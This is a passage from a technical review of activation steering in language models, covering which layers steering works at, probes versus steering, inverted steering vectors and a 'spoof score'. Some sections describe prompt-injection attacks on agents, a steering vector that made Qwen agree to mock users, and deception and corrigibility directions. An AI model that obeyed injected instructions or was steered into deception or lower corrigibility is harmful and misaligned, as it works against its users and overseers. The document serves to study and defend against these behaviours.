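| Model | Number of layers | Layers chosen for the seven behaviours | Fraction of depth |
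|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layer for steering depended more on the model than on the behaviour. All seven behaviours in Qwen2.5 responded best at a greater depth than any behaviour in the other three models, so a rule of thumb learned on Llama 2 would put the vector at the wrong layer in Qwen2.5. Behaviour also had some effect. In Llama 3.1, for example, the best layer was 12 for short-term reward and 16 for sycophancy.

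The first stage could have missed some late layers. A layer that barely responds at α = 1 but responds well at α = 2 would be tested again only if it were close to the peak.

A separate experiment suggests that differences in steering strength don't fully explain the peak in the middle layers. Raj steered one behaviour and measured the change in another, scaling each steering vector to 20% of the residual stream's typical length at that layer. Averaged over the four models, the change was about 0.036 at 0.42 of the network's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested. These are side effects, which may not vary with depth in the same way as the intended effect. The deepest point tested was 0.75, so the experiment doesn't cover the last quarter of the network.

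Raj then measured how much steering at the chosen layers reduced performance on three benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, school science and common sense. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, the procedure picked the most effective strength that kept this loss within a limit. A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks.

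| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with any usable strength | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The behavioural effect was stable, with an average gain of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Under the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 interventions changed behaviour on new questions, and most failed because of the benchmarks. Some of those failures may be statistical, because with about 1,500 questions per benchmark it is hard to rule out a one-point loss even when there is none.

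Scores fell more on benchmarks outside the protected set. At the strengths chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 10 points on average. However, that test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations.

Raj chose the layer before looking at capability, so the study doesn't show whether a slightly less effective layer would have done much less damage. If so, that layer might be better for practical use.

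### Where a concept is readable and where it is steerable

A common shortcut is to train a linear probe at each layer, rather than test steering at each one, and then steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate. The probe is a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that takes text, audio and images as input.

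The researchers steered the model towards joy, anger and sadness at one layer at a time, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in the generated text. The steering direction at each layer was the mean difference between activations on emotional and neutral examples, after removing the two directions along which activations varied most. At every layer, they scaled the added vector to the same fraction of the activation's length, either 8% or 12%. With 20 prompts and five random seeds per condition, the experiment produced 16,800 texts.

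Steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. At the higher strength, the probability of joy rose most at layer 18 (by 0.194), that of anger at layer 17 (by 0.079) and that of sadness at layer 20 (by 0.040). For the three emotions together, the effect peaked at layer 20 at the higher strength and at layer 18 at the lower one. The probe's accuracy kept rising with depth up to layer 27, the last layer.

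The shortcut would therefore have picked one of the worst layers. In a follow-up with 30 prompts, the joy vector at layer 27 raised the probability of joy by 0.021, about as much as a random direction did (0.019). Steering failed at this late layer but showed no sign of reversing.

Wang, Dang and colleagues describe the gap between good and bad layers as 26-fold, which is misleading because it compares steering at layer 27 alone with steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together, which gave +0.549. Steering at layer 18 alone gave +0.152, about seven times the result at layer 27, though its confidence interval just includes zero. Ratios like these are also unstable when the smaller number can't be distinguished from zero. The full sweep is better evidence than either ratio.

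Across the 28 layers, probe accuracy still correlated with steering effect, at 0.36 for the lower steering strength and 0.45 for the higher one. Before the experiment, the team had decided to count the two as dissociated if the correlation was below 0.30 or if their peaks were at least five layers apart. Only the second criterion was met. A probe can still help rule out layers where the concept isn't represented yet, but the layer where it is most accurate is a poor guide to the best place to steer.

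The team repeated the sweep in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best steering layers lie between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, and the paper calls this band an architectural invariant. That claim seems too strong, given that it rests on three models and the band covers a quarter of the network. All of the best layers Raj found in Llama 2 come before this band. In MiniCPM, steering towards joy at four layers at once had no detectable effect (+0.022, with an interval that includes zero). When a model hardly responds to steering, which of the 36 measurements comes out highest may be mostly chance.

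### Large late shifts, unchanged actions

The emotion sweep scaled its pushes to the same relative size, but a study of AI agents shows that late steering can fail even when the push is far larger than one that works earlier. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a tool result. They computed a unit direction *u* that separates activations after injected text from activations after clean text. They used it mainly to detect attacks, but in an appendix they also tried to steer with it.

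They took cases in which Qwen3-14B had carried out the attacker's instruction, went back to the point just before the action, and let the model continue with the edit

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h^{\top}u - \mu)\,u$$

where μ is the average projection of clean activations onto *u*. At α = 1, this sets the projection to its normal value for clean text. At α = 2, it moves the projection equally far past that value. An attempt succeeded if the attacker's action disappeared and the agent coherently continued the user's task.

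| Fraction of depth | Gap between injected and clean text along *u* | Success at α = 1 | Success at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 14 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.65 | 61 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 99 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 0% | 0% |

The edit grows with the gap, so it was roughly eight times as large at 0.90 of depth as at 0.50, yet it rescued no cases at 0.90. Each cell covers only six cases, but a larger run with 37 cases showed the same pattern. In that run, at α = 2, steering succeeded in 48 of 111 attempts at the three middle depths and in 5 of 111 at the other three.

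Activations usually grow in magnitude with depth, so a push eight times as large may be much less than eight times as large relative to the activation it changes. Still, the larger push moved the projection past its value for clean text at every depth, but it changed the agent's behavior only in the middle layers. A monitor that measured only the projection would have rated the late edits as the most successful.

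Wang, Zhang and colleagues think that by the late layers the action is already decided and steering only corrupts the wording. Their score doesn't separate the two parts of this explanation, because it counts an agent as failing whether it obeys the attacker or writes nonsense.

The experiment also could not have detected a reversal. In every case the agent had already obeyed the attacker, and without steering it did so again in all 222 control runs. If a late edit had made the model more inclined to obey, the success rate would still have been zero. Testing for reversal would require cases where the agent had ignored the injected instruction.

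### Function vectors and task vectors

Besides steering broad tendencies like emotions and refusal, researchers have steered models to perform specific tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word, without instructions or worked examples in the prompt. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this on models from many families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

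A task vector is the hidden state at some layer after a prompt with five worked examples. It replaces the hidden state at the same layer when the prompt has no examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and it is added to the hidden state, as in ordinary steering. Da Silva and colleagues tried both kinds of vector at every layer and measured how much of the five-example accuracy each one recovered.

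The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models didn't respond to steering at any layer. Even at the best layer for each combination of model and task, task vectors recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 35% of combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with default settings and 52% after a search over strengths and numbers of heads. For task vectors, accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average across layers, so choosing a slightly wrong layer could greatly reduce accuracy.

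The difference between 20% and 52% matters when interpreting a flat sweep. In one Mistral model, a function vector for naming capital cities did nothing until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total. A sweep with 16 heads would have shown failure at every layer, although the model could do the task with a better vector.

Failure at every layer tested also shouldn't count as late-layer failure. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports steering at three layers in each of five model families. Four families responded, but Gemma-4 stayed at its baseline at all three layers. Because steering didn't work at an earlier layer in Gemma-4 either, there is no reason to attribute the failure to depth.

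### Has anyone shown a late-layer reversal?

The claim that steering reverses at late layers is much stronger than the claim that it fails there. A clean demonstration would use the same prompts and the same measure at every layer. The effects of adding and subtracting the vector would both have to change sign at the later layer, by more than with random directions of comparable strength, and the text would have to stay fluent.

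There is no known clean demonstration of reversal in any model or task. A wider search could still find one, because many papers describe only their best layer, and a small negative effect near the end of a network could easily appear in a heat map without comment. Several published results look like reversals, but each lacks something needed to establish one.

In the closest study, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral dilemmas in four steps. Another model then scored how much each step relied on different ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or duty-based ethics. They call a change in the dominant framework from one step to the next "drift", and they tried to reduce it with steering. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering reduced drift by an average of 0.8% at the early layers they tested and 0.4% at the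 middle layers, but increased it by 1.3% at the late layers (60 to 80).

These signs match the definition of a late-layer reversal, but the sweep never ran the steered model. Huang and colleagues took stored activations from 30 reasoning traces, added a single direction computed at layer 63, and gave the result to the linear probe for whichever layer they were testing. The edit did not pass on to later layers, and the model wrote no text. With *W* and *b* for the probe's weights, its scores after the edit are

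$$W(h + \alpha v) + b = (Wh + b) + \alpha Wv$$

The extra term α*Wv* is the same for every step of every trace, so the sweep shows how 14 separately trained probes respond to one fixed direction, not how the model would respond.

The effect is also tiny. Huang and colleagues note that a 6.7% change corresponds to a shift of two steps, so an average of 1.3% over five late layers comes to about two extra framework changes across all five. They call their estimates noisy and base no causal claims on them. They did steer the same model while it was writing, but only at layer 63, so that experiment doesn't allow a comparison across depths.

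*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, using vectors meant to make them refuse or recognise a conflict where appropriate. Steering usually worked best in the middle-to-late layers, but very late edits could lower performance, especially in Granite, a model family from IBM. Unlike the moral-reasoning sweep, this one steered the models while they generated answers. But it compared only α = 0 with α = 1, on 80 examples. Without results for negative α, we can't tell whether a vector that lowers performance has the opposite of its intended effect or simply damages the output.

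Azizi and colleagues also found negative effects at specific layers. Adding the vector changed the sycophancy score by −0.028 at layer 19 of a Mistral model, the toxicity score by −0.010 at layer 20 of a Llama model, and the refusal score by −0.006 at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. These changes are very small, and a negative effect at one layer doesn't show that depth is the cause. In the Qwen model, adding the refusal vector also lowered the number of refusals at layer 10, so the problem there isn't limited to late layers.

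Combining different studies can make a reversal appear where there is none. Raj found that layer 18 was the best place to steer refusal in a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, while Azizi and colleagues got a negative result at layer 20. But the two studies used different vectors, and Raj scored multiple-choice answers while Azizi and colleagues scored the first word of a free response. Any of these differences could account for the change of sign, so the results don't establish that the effect flips within two layers.

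Torop and colleagues found inverted steering vectors in 15 combinations of model and concept. These are better evidence of reversal in general, but the definition of an inverted vector doesn't involve a change of sign between layers.

### Late edits that do work

Steering can also work at late layers. In both Qwen2.5 models above, the best layers were around two thirds or three quarters of the way through the network. In tests of the Linear Accessibility Profile, a tool for predicting where steering will work, a few concepts responded only to late edits.

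*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) likewise reports that the useful region depends strongly on the concept. It suggests finding this region with little compute by measuring, before any steering, how well the training differences agree in direction at each layer. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well at a suitable strength. Agreement was misleading when Braun compared different kinds of prompt, but it seems better suited to comparing layers with the same prompts, as this paper does.

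The strongest evidence against a general late-layer limit comes from trained vectors. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors trained separately for each layer to improve a model's reasoning. The vectors performed similarly at every layer, but the one at the last layer seemed to work differently. Its effect on the final activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the effects of the others, compared with 0.75 or above among those others.

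The mean-difference method chooses a vector for how well it describes the examples, rather than for its effect on the output, as training does. When a mean difference fails at a late layer, a different vector at the same layer might therefore still work. At the very end of the network, adding a token's row of the unembedding matrix directly raises that token's logit, so steering towards a single word is almost guaranteed to work. It is much less clear whether such an edit can produce a broad change in behaviour, such as more honesty.

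### What a layer sweep mixes together

Because an ordinary sweep computes a new vector at each layer, a late failure could come from the vector or from the place. Swapping the vectors between layers 12 and 25 would help to tell these apart:

| | Added at layer 12 | Added at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from layer 12 | Works | ? |
| Vector from layer 25 | ? | Fails |

If the vector from layer 25 works at layer 12, the problem is more likely to be layer 25 itself than the vector. The layer 25 vector was probably bad if the vector from layer 12 works in its place. If neither vector works at the other layer, the result is ambiguous, because the same direction can mean different things at different layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* gives a reason to expect this. It found that the effect of one layer's vector, measured several layers later, was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained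 for that later layer, even though both vectors improved performance by similar amounts.

Strength is another problem. Suppose that a steering vector has length 5 at every layer, while the typical activation has length 10 at layer 5 and length 100 at layer 25. The same α then makes a 50% change early on and a 5% change later. A late failure in this sweep might only mean that the push was too weak. In practice, mean-difference vectors often get longer with depth too, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious without measuring both lengths. Raj's measure of relative strength does this:

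$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_\ell}{r_\ell}$$

where *m* is the average length of the steering vectors at layer ℓ and *r* is the typical length of the residual stream there.

The way steering vectors are scaled can distort comparisons between layers. According to *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, scaling by each layer's typical activation length gives α the same meaning at every depth. But the published code also multiplies the push by 1 − ℓ/31, which shrinks it steadily to zero at layer 31, so any comparison of layers with that code would show weaker late effects by construction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction taken from the last token of each prompt but scaled by the average activation length over all positions, including padding, so the steering strength depends partly on how much padding a prompt has.

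Comparing layers at equal relative strength also doesn't establish what strength is realistic. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors with the natural changes in a model's activations when it switches to a different task. The vectors that worked were much larger than the natural changes and had almost no effect when scaled down to the same size. Whether a layer counts as steerable can therefore depend on the steering strength the experimenter chooses.

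Token position matters too, and more so at late layers. An edit at an earlier token can affect the next word only if attention in a later layer carries the change forward, and fewer layers remain to do this as depth increases. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that, in a model that reads images, adding vectors at the image tokens had less and less effect with depth. Setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the output, so the model was apparently no longer using those positions. Steering at the answer tokens might still have worked at those layers.

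*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction in a Gemma model that was readable at layer 18, but adding it there at only the final token had no effect on behaviour. The paper proposes trying each layer from 14 to 22 and editing all token positions before concluding that the model can't be steered this way.

Finally, the best layer for changing logits may not be the best layer for changing text. Raj chose layers and strengths on multiple-choice questions, then had a language model rate open-ended answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

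| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the refusal score, but adding it did not raise the score. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both slightly increased hallucination. The smaller differences may be noise, because there were 24 prompts per behaviour and no human checked the ratings.

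Scoring text doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the result then depends on the judge. Wang, Dang and colleagues reported a gain of 0.549 for joy with their emotion classifier and 30 prompts. With GPT-5.5 as the judge and 150 prompts, the gain for joy was 0.246, and the gains for sadness and anger fell to just 0.023 and 0.024. The layer sweep used only the classifier, so the already small peaks for sadness and anger might move or disappear under a different judge.

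## Can a direction that detects a concept push behaviour the opposite way?

A direction can push behaviour away from a concept even when it detects that concept almost perfectly. Detection takes the inner product of the direction *w* with the activation *h* and treats a high score as a sign of the concept. Steering adds α*w* to *h*, and its effect depends on what the later layers compute from the changed activation. A detector's accuracy doesn't measure that effect, because accuracy depends only on how activations differ between texts.

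Suppose only two entries of the residual stream matter. The entry *x*₁ is higher by 1 in texts that show the concept, but it also contains noise, for instance from the length of the text. The entry *x*₂ contains the same noise and no information about the concept. The best detector is *x*₁ − *x*₂, because the subtraction removes the noise. Suppose also that the later layers produce the behaviour in proportion to *x*₁ + 2*x*₂.

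| Direction | AUC as a detector | Change in behaviour when added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | +1 |
| Best detector, (1, −1) | 1.00 | −1 |

AUC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. The 0.76 assumes bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. Texts with the concept show more of the behaviour on average, and the detector classifies every text correctly. Adding the detector's direction still suppresses the behaviour, because it raises *x*₁ but also lowers *x*₂.

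### How detectors perform as steering vectors

In real models, good detectors often turn out to be weak steering vectors rather than reversed ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a whole family of directions between the best detector and the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is small, the formula corrects for this variation, as subtracting *x*₂ does in the example. The correction disappears when λ is very large, leaving only the mean difference.

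The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The steering strength was set so that every direction changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best detectors had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. A sweep over ten layers per model was consistent with this in 59 of 60 cases, although its criterion also allowed ties.

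For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, it did about as well (99% to 111%). All of these effects had the intended sign.

However, the mean difference isn't always the better choice for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as one asking for JSON and another for plain text, in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 12, a mean difference separated the classes best, but steering with it had a success score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four classifiers' directions, one per conflict, scored 0.530.

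Sometimes a direction that detects a concept has little or no effect on behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along the directions of hallucination probes corrected 0% of errors across several model architectures and sizes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe relies on it heavily but changing it has almost no effect. Probes trained without a penalty on large weights are especially prone to relying on such directions.

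Weak detection could explain some of these failures. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing a direction had no effect on behaviour in the models where its detection score was 0.632 and 0.710, although even the lower score was statistically significant. In the model where the score was 0.778, removal reduced how often the model flipped its answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold. Very accurate detectors can also fail in a worse way, by reliably pushing behaviour in the wrong direction.

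### Inverted steering vectors

Torop and colleagues found directions that detect a concept but push behaviour the opposite way in the outputs of single attention heads. They examined an assumption behind inference-time intervention, which picks the heads that best detect a concept and pushes all of them towards it. For each head, they computed the difference between its mean outputs on examples with and without the concept. They then steered that head alone and measured the average concept score *S*(α) at many strengths.

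An inverted steering vector has to meet three conditions:

- It detects the concept well. The AUC had to be at least 0.85, or 0.80 for truthfulness, with stricter limits in the largest model to save computing time.
- It has a large effect in the wrong direction, measured as

$$\text{effect} = \max_{\alpha \le 0} S(\alpha) - \min_{\alpha \ge 0} S(\alpha)$$

- The score falls fairly steadily as α rises. The rank correlation between α and *S*(α), which is −1 if the score falls at every step, had to be −0.5 or lower.

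A regular steering vector meets the same conditions with the signs reversed. Only steering strengths that leave the output intact count. In the multiple-choice tests, Torop and colleagues excluded any strength α that produced more invalid answers than usual or made the model choose the same option more than 80% of the time.

The effect can never be negative, because α = 0 belongs to both ranges in the formula. A U-shaped curve like the one in Luikham's deception experiment could therefore have a large inverted effect and a large regular effect at once. The third condition requires a steady fall in order to exclude such curves.

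The main experiments tested Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B on corrigibility, refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring short-term rewards). For each of the 15 pairs of model and concept, Torop and colleagues used validation questions to pick the three inverted and three regular vectors with the largest effects, then measured those effects again on test questions. This gave 45 vectors of each kind.

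One of the clearest examples is a head in Qwen that detects wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97. Its effect was 0.5 and its rank correlation was −1, so the wealth-seeking score fell with every increase in α.

Inverted vectors also change what models write. In one test, a user asked Qwen to agree to make fun of people who ask basic arithmetic questions. The unsteered model politely declined. When Torop and colleagues subtracted an inverted corrigibility vector (α = −30), the model agreed and suggested a joke, although the subtraction should have made it less willing to accept the change.

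The selection procedure produced the equal numbers of inverted and regular vectors, so measuring how common each kind is requires a full count, which was done in Gemma. That count includes every head that passed the detection threshold, counted separately for each concept, and the outputs of whole layers (the residual stream). It uses a stricter threshold, an absolute rank correlation of at least 0.8.

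| | Candidates | Inverted, effect at least 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 | Regular, effect at least 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 / 42 / 21 | 95 / 52 / 32 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 8 |

Among the 180 head vectors with an effect of at least 0.1, 47% were inverted. Detection therefore predicts the sign of a single head's steering effect only slightly better than chance in this model. It predicts the sign much better for whole layers, where inverted vectors were rarer and weaker.

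### Why heads might reverse more often than layers

Torop and colleagues don't explain this difference, but simple arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose the later layers computed a behaviour score from the residual stream *h* as an inner product *u*·*h*. Adding the mean difference Δμ would change the score by *u*·Δμ, which is the difference in average score between examples with the concept and examples without it. As long as the examples with the concept score higher on average, adding the mean difference of the whole residual stream would raise the score.

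This is not guaranteed for a single head. The difference between the classes is a sum of contributions from many heads, and some can be negative even if the total is positive. If three heads contribute +3, +2 and −1, all three may detect the concept well, but pushing the third along its own mean difference lowers the score. A layer's output combines all these contributions, so the negative ones are mostly outweighed.

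Real transformers aren't linear after the steered layer, which could explain the few inverted vectors in whole layers. To test the explanation, one could measure how much each head's output contributes to the behaviour score and check whether the inverted heads are the ones with negative contributions.

### Finding the sign without generating text

Steering every head at dozens of strengths and judging the resulting text takes a lot of compute. Torop and colleagues found a way to use less, predicting the sign of steering's effect on behaviour from its effect on later heads. Their method uses questions without answers and takes measurements at the last token, before the model generates anything.

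1. Run the model normally on each question *q*. For every later head *j* that detects the concept well, record the inner product of its output *a*ⱼ with its own mean difference μⱼ.
2. Steer the head under test with strength α and record the same inner products again.
3. For each later head, average the change over the questions and divide it by the standard deviation of the unsteered values:

$$\kappa_j(\alpha) = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_q\big[(a_j(q;\alpha) - a_j(q))\cdot\mu_j\big]}{\mathrm{sd}_q\big[a_j(q)\cdot\mu_j\big]}$$

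4. Repeat this at many strengths and fit a straight line to κⱼ against α. Torop and colleagues call its slope the representation response.
5. Average the slopes over all the later heads. They call this average the spoof score.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes heads comparable. Suppose that at α = −10, 0 and 10, κ is 0.3, 0 and −0.3 for one later head, and 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for another. The slopes are −0.03 and −0.01, and the spoof score is −0.02. The negative score predicts that the vector is inverted.

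The name "spoof" refers to a false signal. Adding the vector makes the steered head's output look as if the concept were present, whether or not it is. A regular vector usually shifts the outputs of later heads towards "present" too, while an inverted vector shifts them towards "absent".

The spoof score separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 82% of them correctly. The AUC rose to 0.99 among the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects. Heads with weak effects are probably harder to classify than these 90, which were all among the strongest in their group.

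For 128 heads, the computation takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 127 hours for generating text at every strength. It can't be used on heads in the last layer, because there are no later heads to measure.

Torop and colleagues describe the response of later heads as a "diagnostic correlate" of the reversal, not its explanation. These heads might pass the reversed signal on to the output, or they might only reflect a change that reaches the output by another route. Blocking the change in those heads while steering would help distinguish these possibilities.

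### Flipping the sign

If some of the selected heads are inverted, ordinary inference-time intervention pushes them the wrong way. Torop and colleagues corrected this by reversing the sign for every head with a negative spoof score. They tested the change on written answers, which a language model scored from 1 to 4 for the concept (0 or 1 for truthfulness). For both versions of the method, they chose the number of heads and the steering strength that worked best on validation questions with at most 5% of answers degraded.

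Flipping improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing each concept in each model. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%. In another comparison, with both methods limited to the same number of heads, flipping did better in 147 of 180 cases.

Refusal in Gemma shows how much the sign can matter:

| Treatment of heads with negative spoof scores | Refusal score when promoting | Refusal score when suppressing |
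|---|---|---|
| No steering of any head | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Steered like the other heads | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Left unsteered | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Steered with the opposite sign | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Ordinary steering had almost no effect in either direction, but this doesn't show that these heads have no control over refusal. Leaving out the heads with negative scores was enough to produce an effect, so they had probably been cancelling the others. Flipping them worked even better, which suggests that they influence refusal as well as detect it.

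All three exceptions were in Qwen. When the aim was to raise truthfulness, flipping lowered it from 0.91 to 0.86. When the aim was to suppress refusal, ordinary steering reduced the score from 2.66 to 2.21, but the flipped version gave 2.72. Flipping based on a spoof score can thus spoil an intervention that already works, so it is worth comparing both versions on a small validation set.

The reversal also occurs with Activation Transport, which rescales and shifts a head's output instead of only adding a vector to it. In three further tests using this method, Torop and colleagues swapped the map that promotes the concept with the one that suppresses it wherever the original spoof score was negative. This improved the results for refusal in Gemma, myopia in Qwen and corrigibility in Olmo.

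### Where inverted heads lie

In all three models, most of the inverted and regular vectors came from similar bands of layers near the middle, whereas the inverted heads would lie deeper than the regular ones if reversal were typical of late layers. Torop and colleagues also found one inverted corrigibility vector each in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. The Llama vector is in layer 15 of 32 and has an AUC of 0.95 and a rank correlation of −0.99.

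The measurements on whole layers contain one possible sign of late-layer reversal. Their largest inverted effect was 0.25, with a rank correlation of −0.71, for refusal at layer 29 of Gemma's 48 layers, about 60% of the way through the network. If the refusal vector from an earlier layer worked as intended in the same sweep, then the effect changed sign with depth under a fixed procedure. The published counts combine all five concepts, so they don't show whether an earlier refusal vector worked, and the inverted effect was measured only on validation questions. Plotting the refusal effect at every layer on new questions would test for this reversal and take little compute.

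### A deception detector that ran the wrong way

Another apparent reversal involves the residual stream and a trained classifier. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared mean differences with logistic regression, a classifier whose weights form a direction, in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, they derived both directions from pairs in which the system prompt described the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other, and the assistant then began the same true statement.

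They tested the directions on AI Liar, a set of 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are the same in both versions, but the system prompt in the deceptive version describes a situation that makes the answer a lie. Both directions detected deception well, with AUCs above 0.95 when averaged over the answer's tokens.

To measure the effect of steering, Bajwa and Poesio showed the model a transcript and asked whether the assistant in it had been deceptive. The readout was the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO". They steered the tokens of the honest transcripts in layers 11 to 15 and expressed the change as a fraction of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts:

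$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{steered honest} - \text{honest}}{\text{deceptive} - \text{honest}}$$

A value of 1 means that steering moved the readout for honest transcripts all the way to the level of deceptive ones.

| Direction | Effect at strength −2 | Effect at strength +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −0.064 | +0.046 |
| Logistic regression | +0.087 | −0.087 |

The effect of the logistic regression direction fell steadily over the whole range, so adding this direction, which detects deception, made the model less likely to call honest transcripts deceptive. This looks like a reversal, but the effect at each end of the range is less than 9% of the normal gap, and the average covers only 27 honest transcripts. A comparison with random directions would show whether an effect of this size is unusual.

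The pattern also didn't carry over to other data. On held-out transcripts of the training type, this direction raised the readout at both ends, by 0.37 at −2 and 0.13 at +2. In a set of role-playing scenarios, the largest increase was again at −2, but Bajwa and Poesio describe the curve as a lopsided U. Negating the direction would therefore not reliably control even the readout.

Steering hardly changed the model's own behaviour. The steered model wrote its own answers to the AI Liar questions, and a judge rated how deceptive they were from 1 to 10. With every direction and strength, the average stayed within 1.4 points of the unsteered score of 2.1. So the direction may have slightly reversed how the model classifies someone else's transcript, but there is no sign that it made the model more or less deceptive.

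In the same study, this readout was not always a reliable substitute for measuring behaviour. On arithmetic questions where the user asserts a wrong answer, the mean difference for sycophancy at strength +1 shifted the readout by −0.92, which suggested a strong reversal. However, the judge's sycophancy rating for the generated answers rose from about 1 to 9.42. The behaviour had therefore moved in the intended direction, although the text was poor, with a coherence score of only 4.17.

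### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Steering along a direction can fail because the output barely responds or because it changes in an unhelpful way. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) separate these causes with a formula for the effect of a small push along the direction.

Let *p* be the model's next-token probabilities. Let *r* be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The matrix *J* (the Jacobian) gives the change in every logit per unit of movement in the activation, so *Jv* is the list of logit changes caused by a small push *v*. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately

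$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

All averages are weighted by the current probabilities. Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes. It is zero if every logit rises by the same amount, because the softmax then leaves the probabilities unchanged. Responsiveness is low when the concept's tokens have almost no probability, or almost all of it. Alignment is positive if the logits of the concept's tokens rise more on average than those of the other tokens.

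Take a prompt after which "green" has probability 0.2, "blue" 0.5 and "red" 0.3, and suppose that the target concept is green:

| Logit changes for green, blue, red | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in probability of "green" per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.79 | +0.22 |
| +1, +2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

Both pushes raise the logit of "green", but the second makes "green" less likely because it raises the logit of "blue" by more. The likely competing words depend on the prompt, so a fixed steering vector can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. This could explain some anti-steerable examples.

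*J* has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every entry of the residual stream, so it is too large to compute in full for every context. To get the capacity of a single direction *v*, Shafran and Geva need only the product *Jv*, which automatic differentiation computes directly. The capacity is the probability-weighted standard deviation of the entries of *Jv*. To measure effects on later words, they repeat this at the following positions and add up the results.

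Finding all the directions with high capacity requires the matrix

$$G = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J$$

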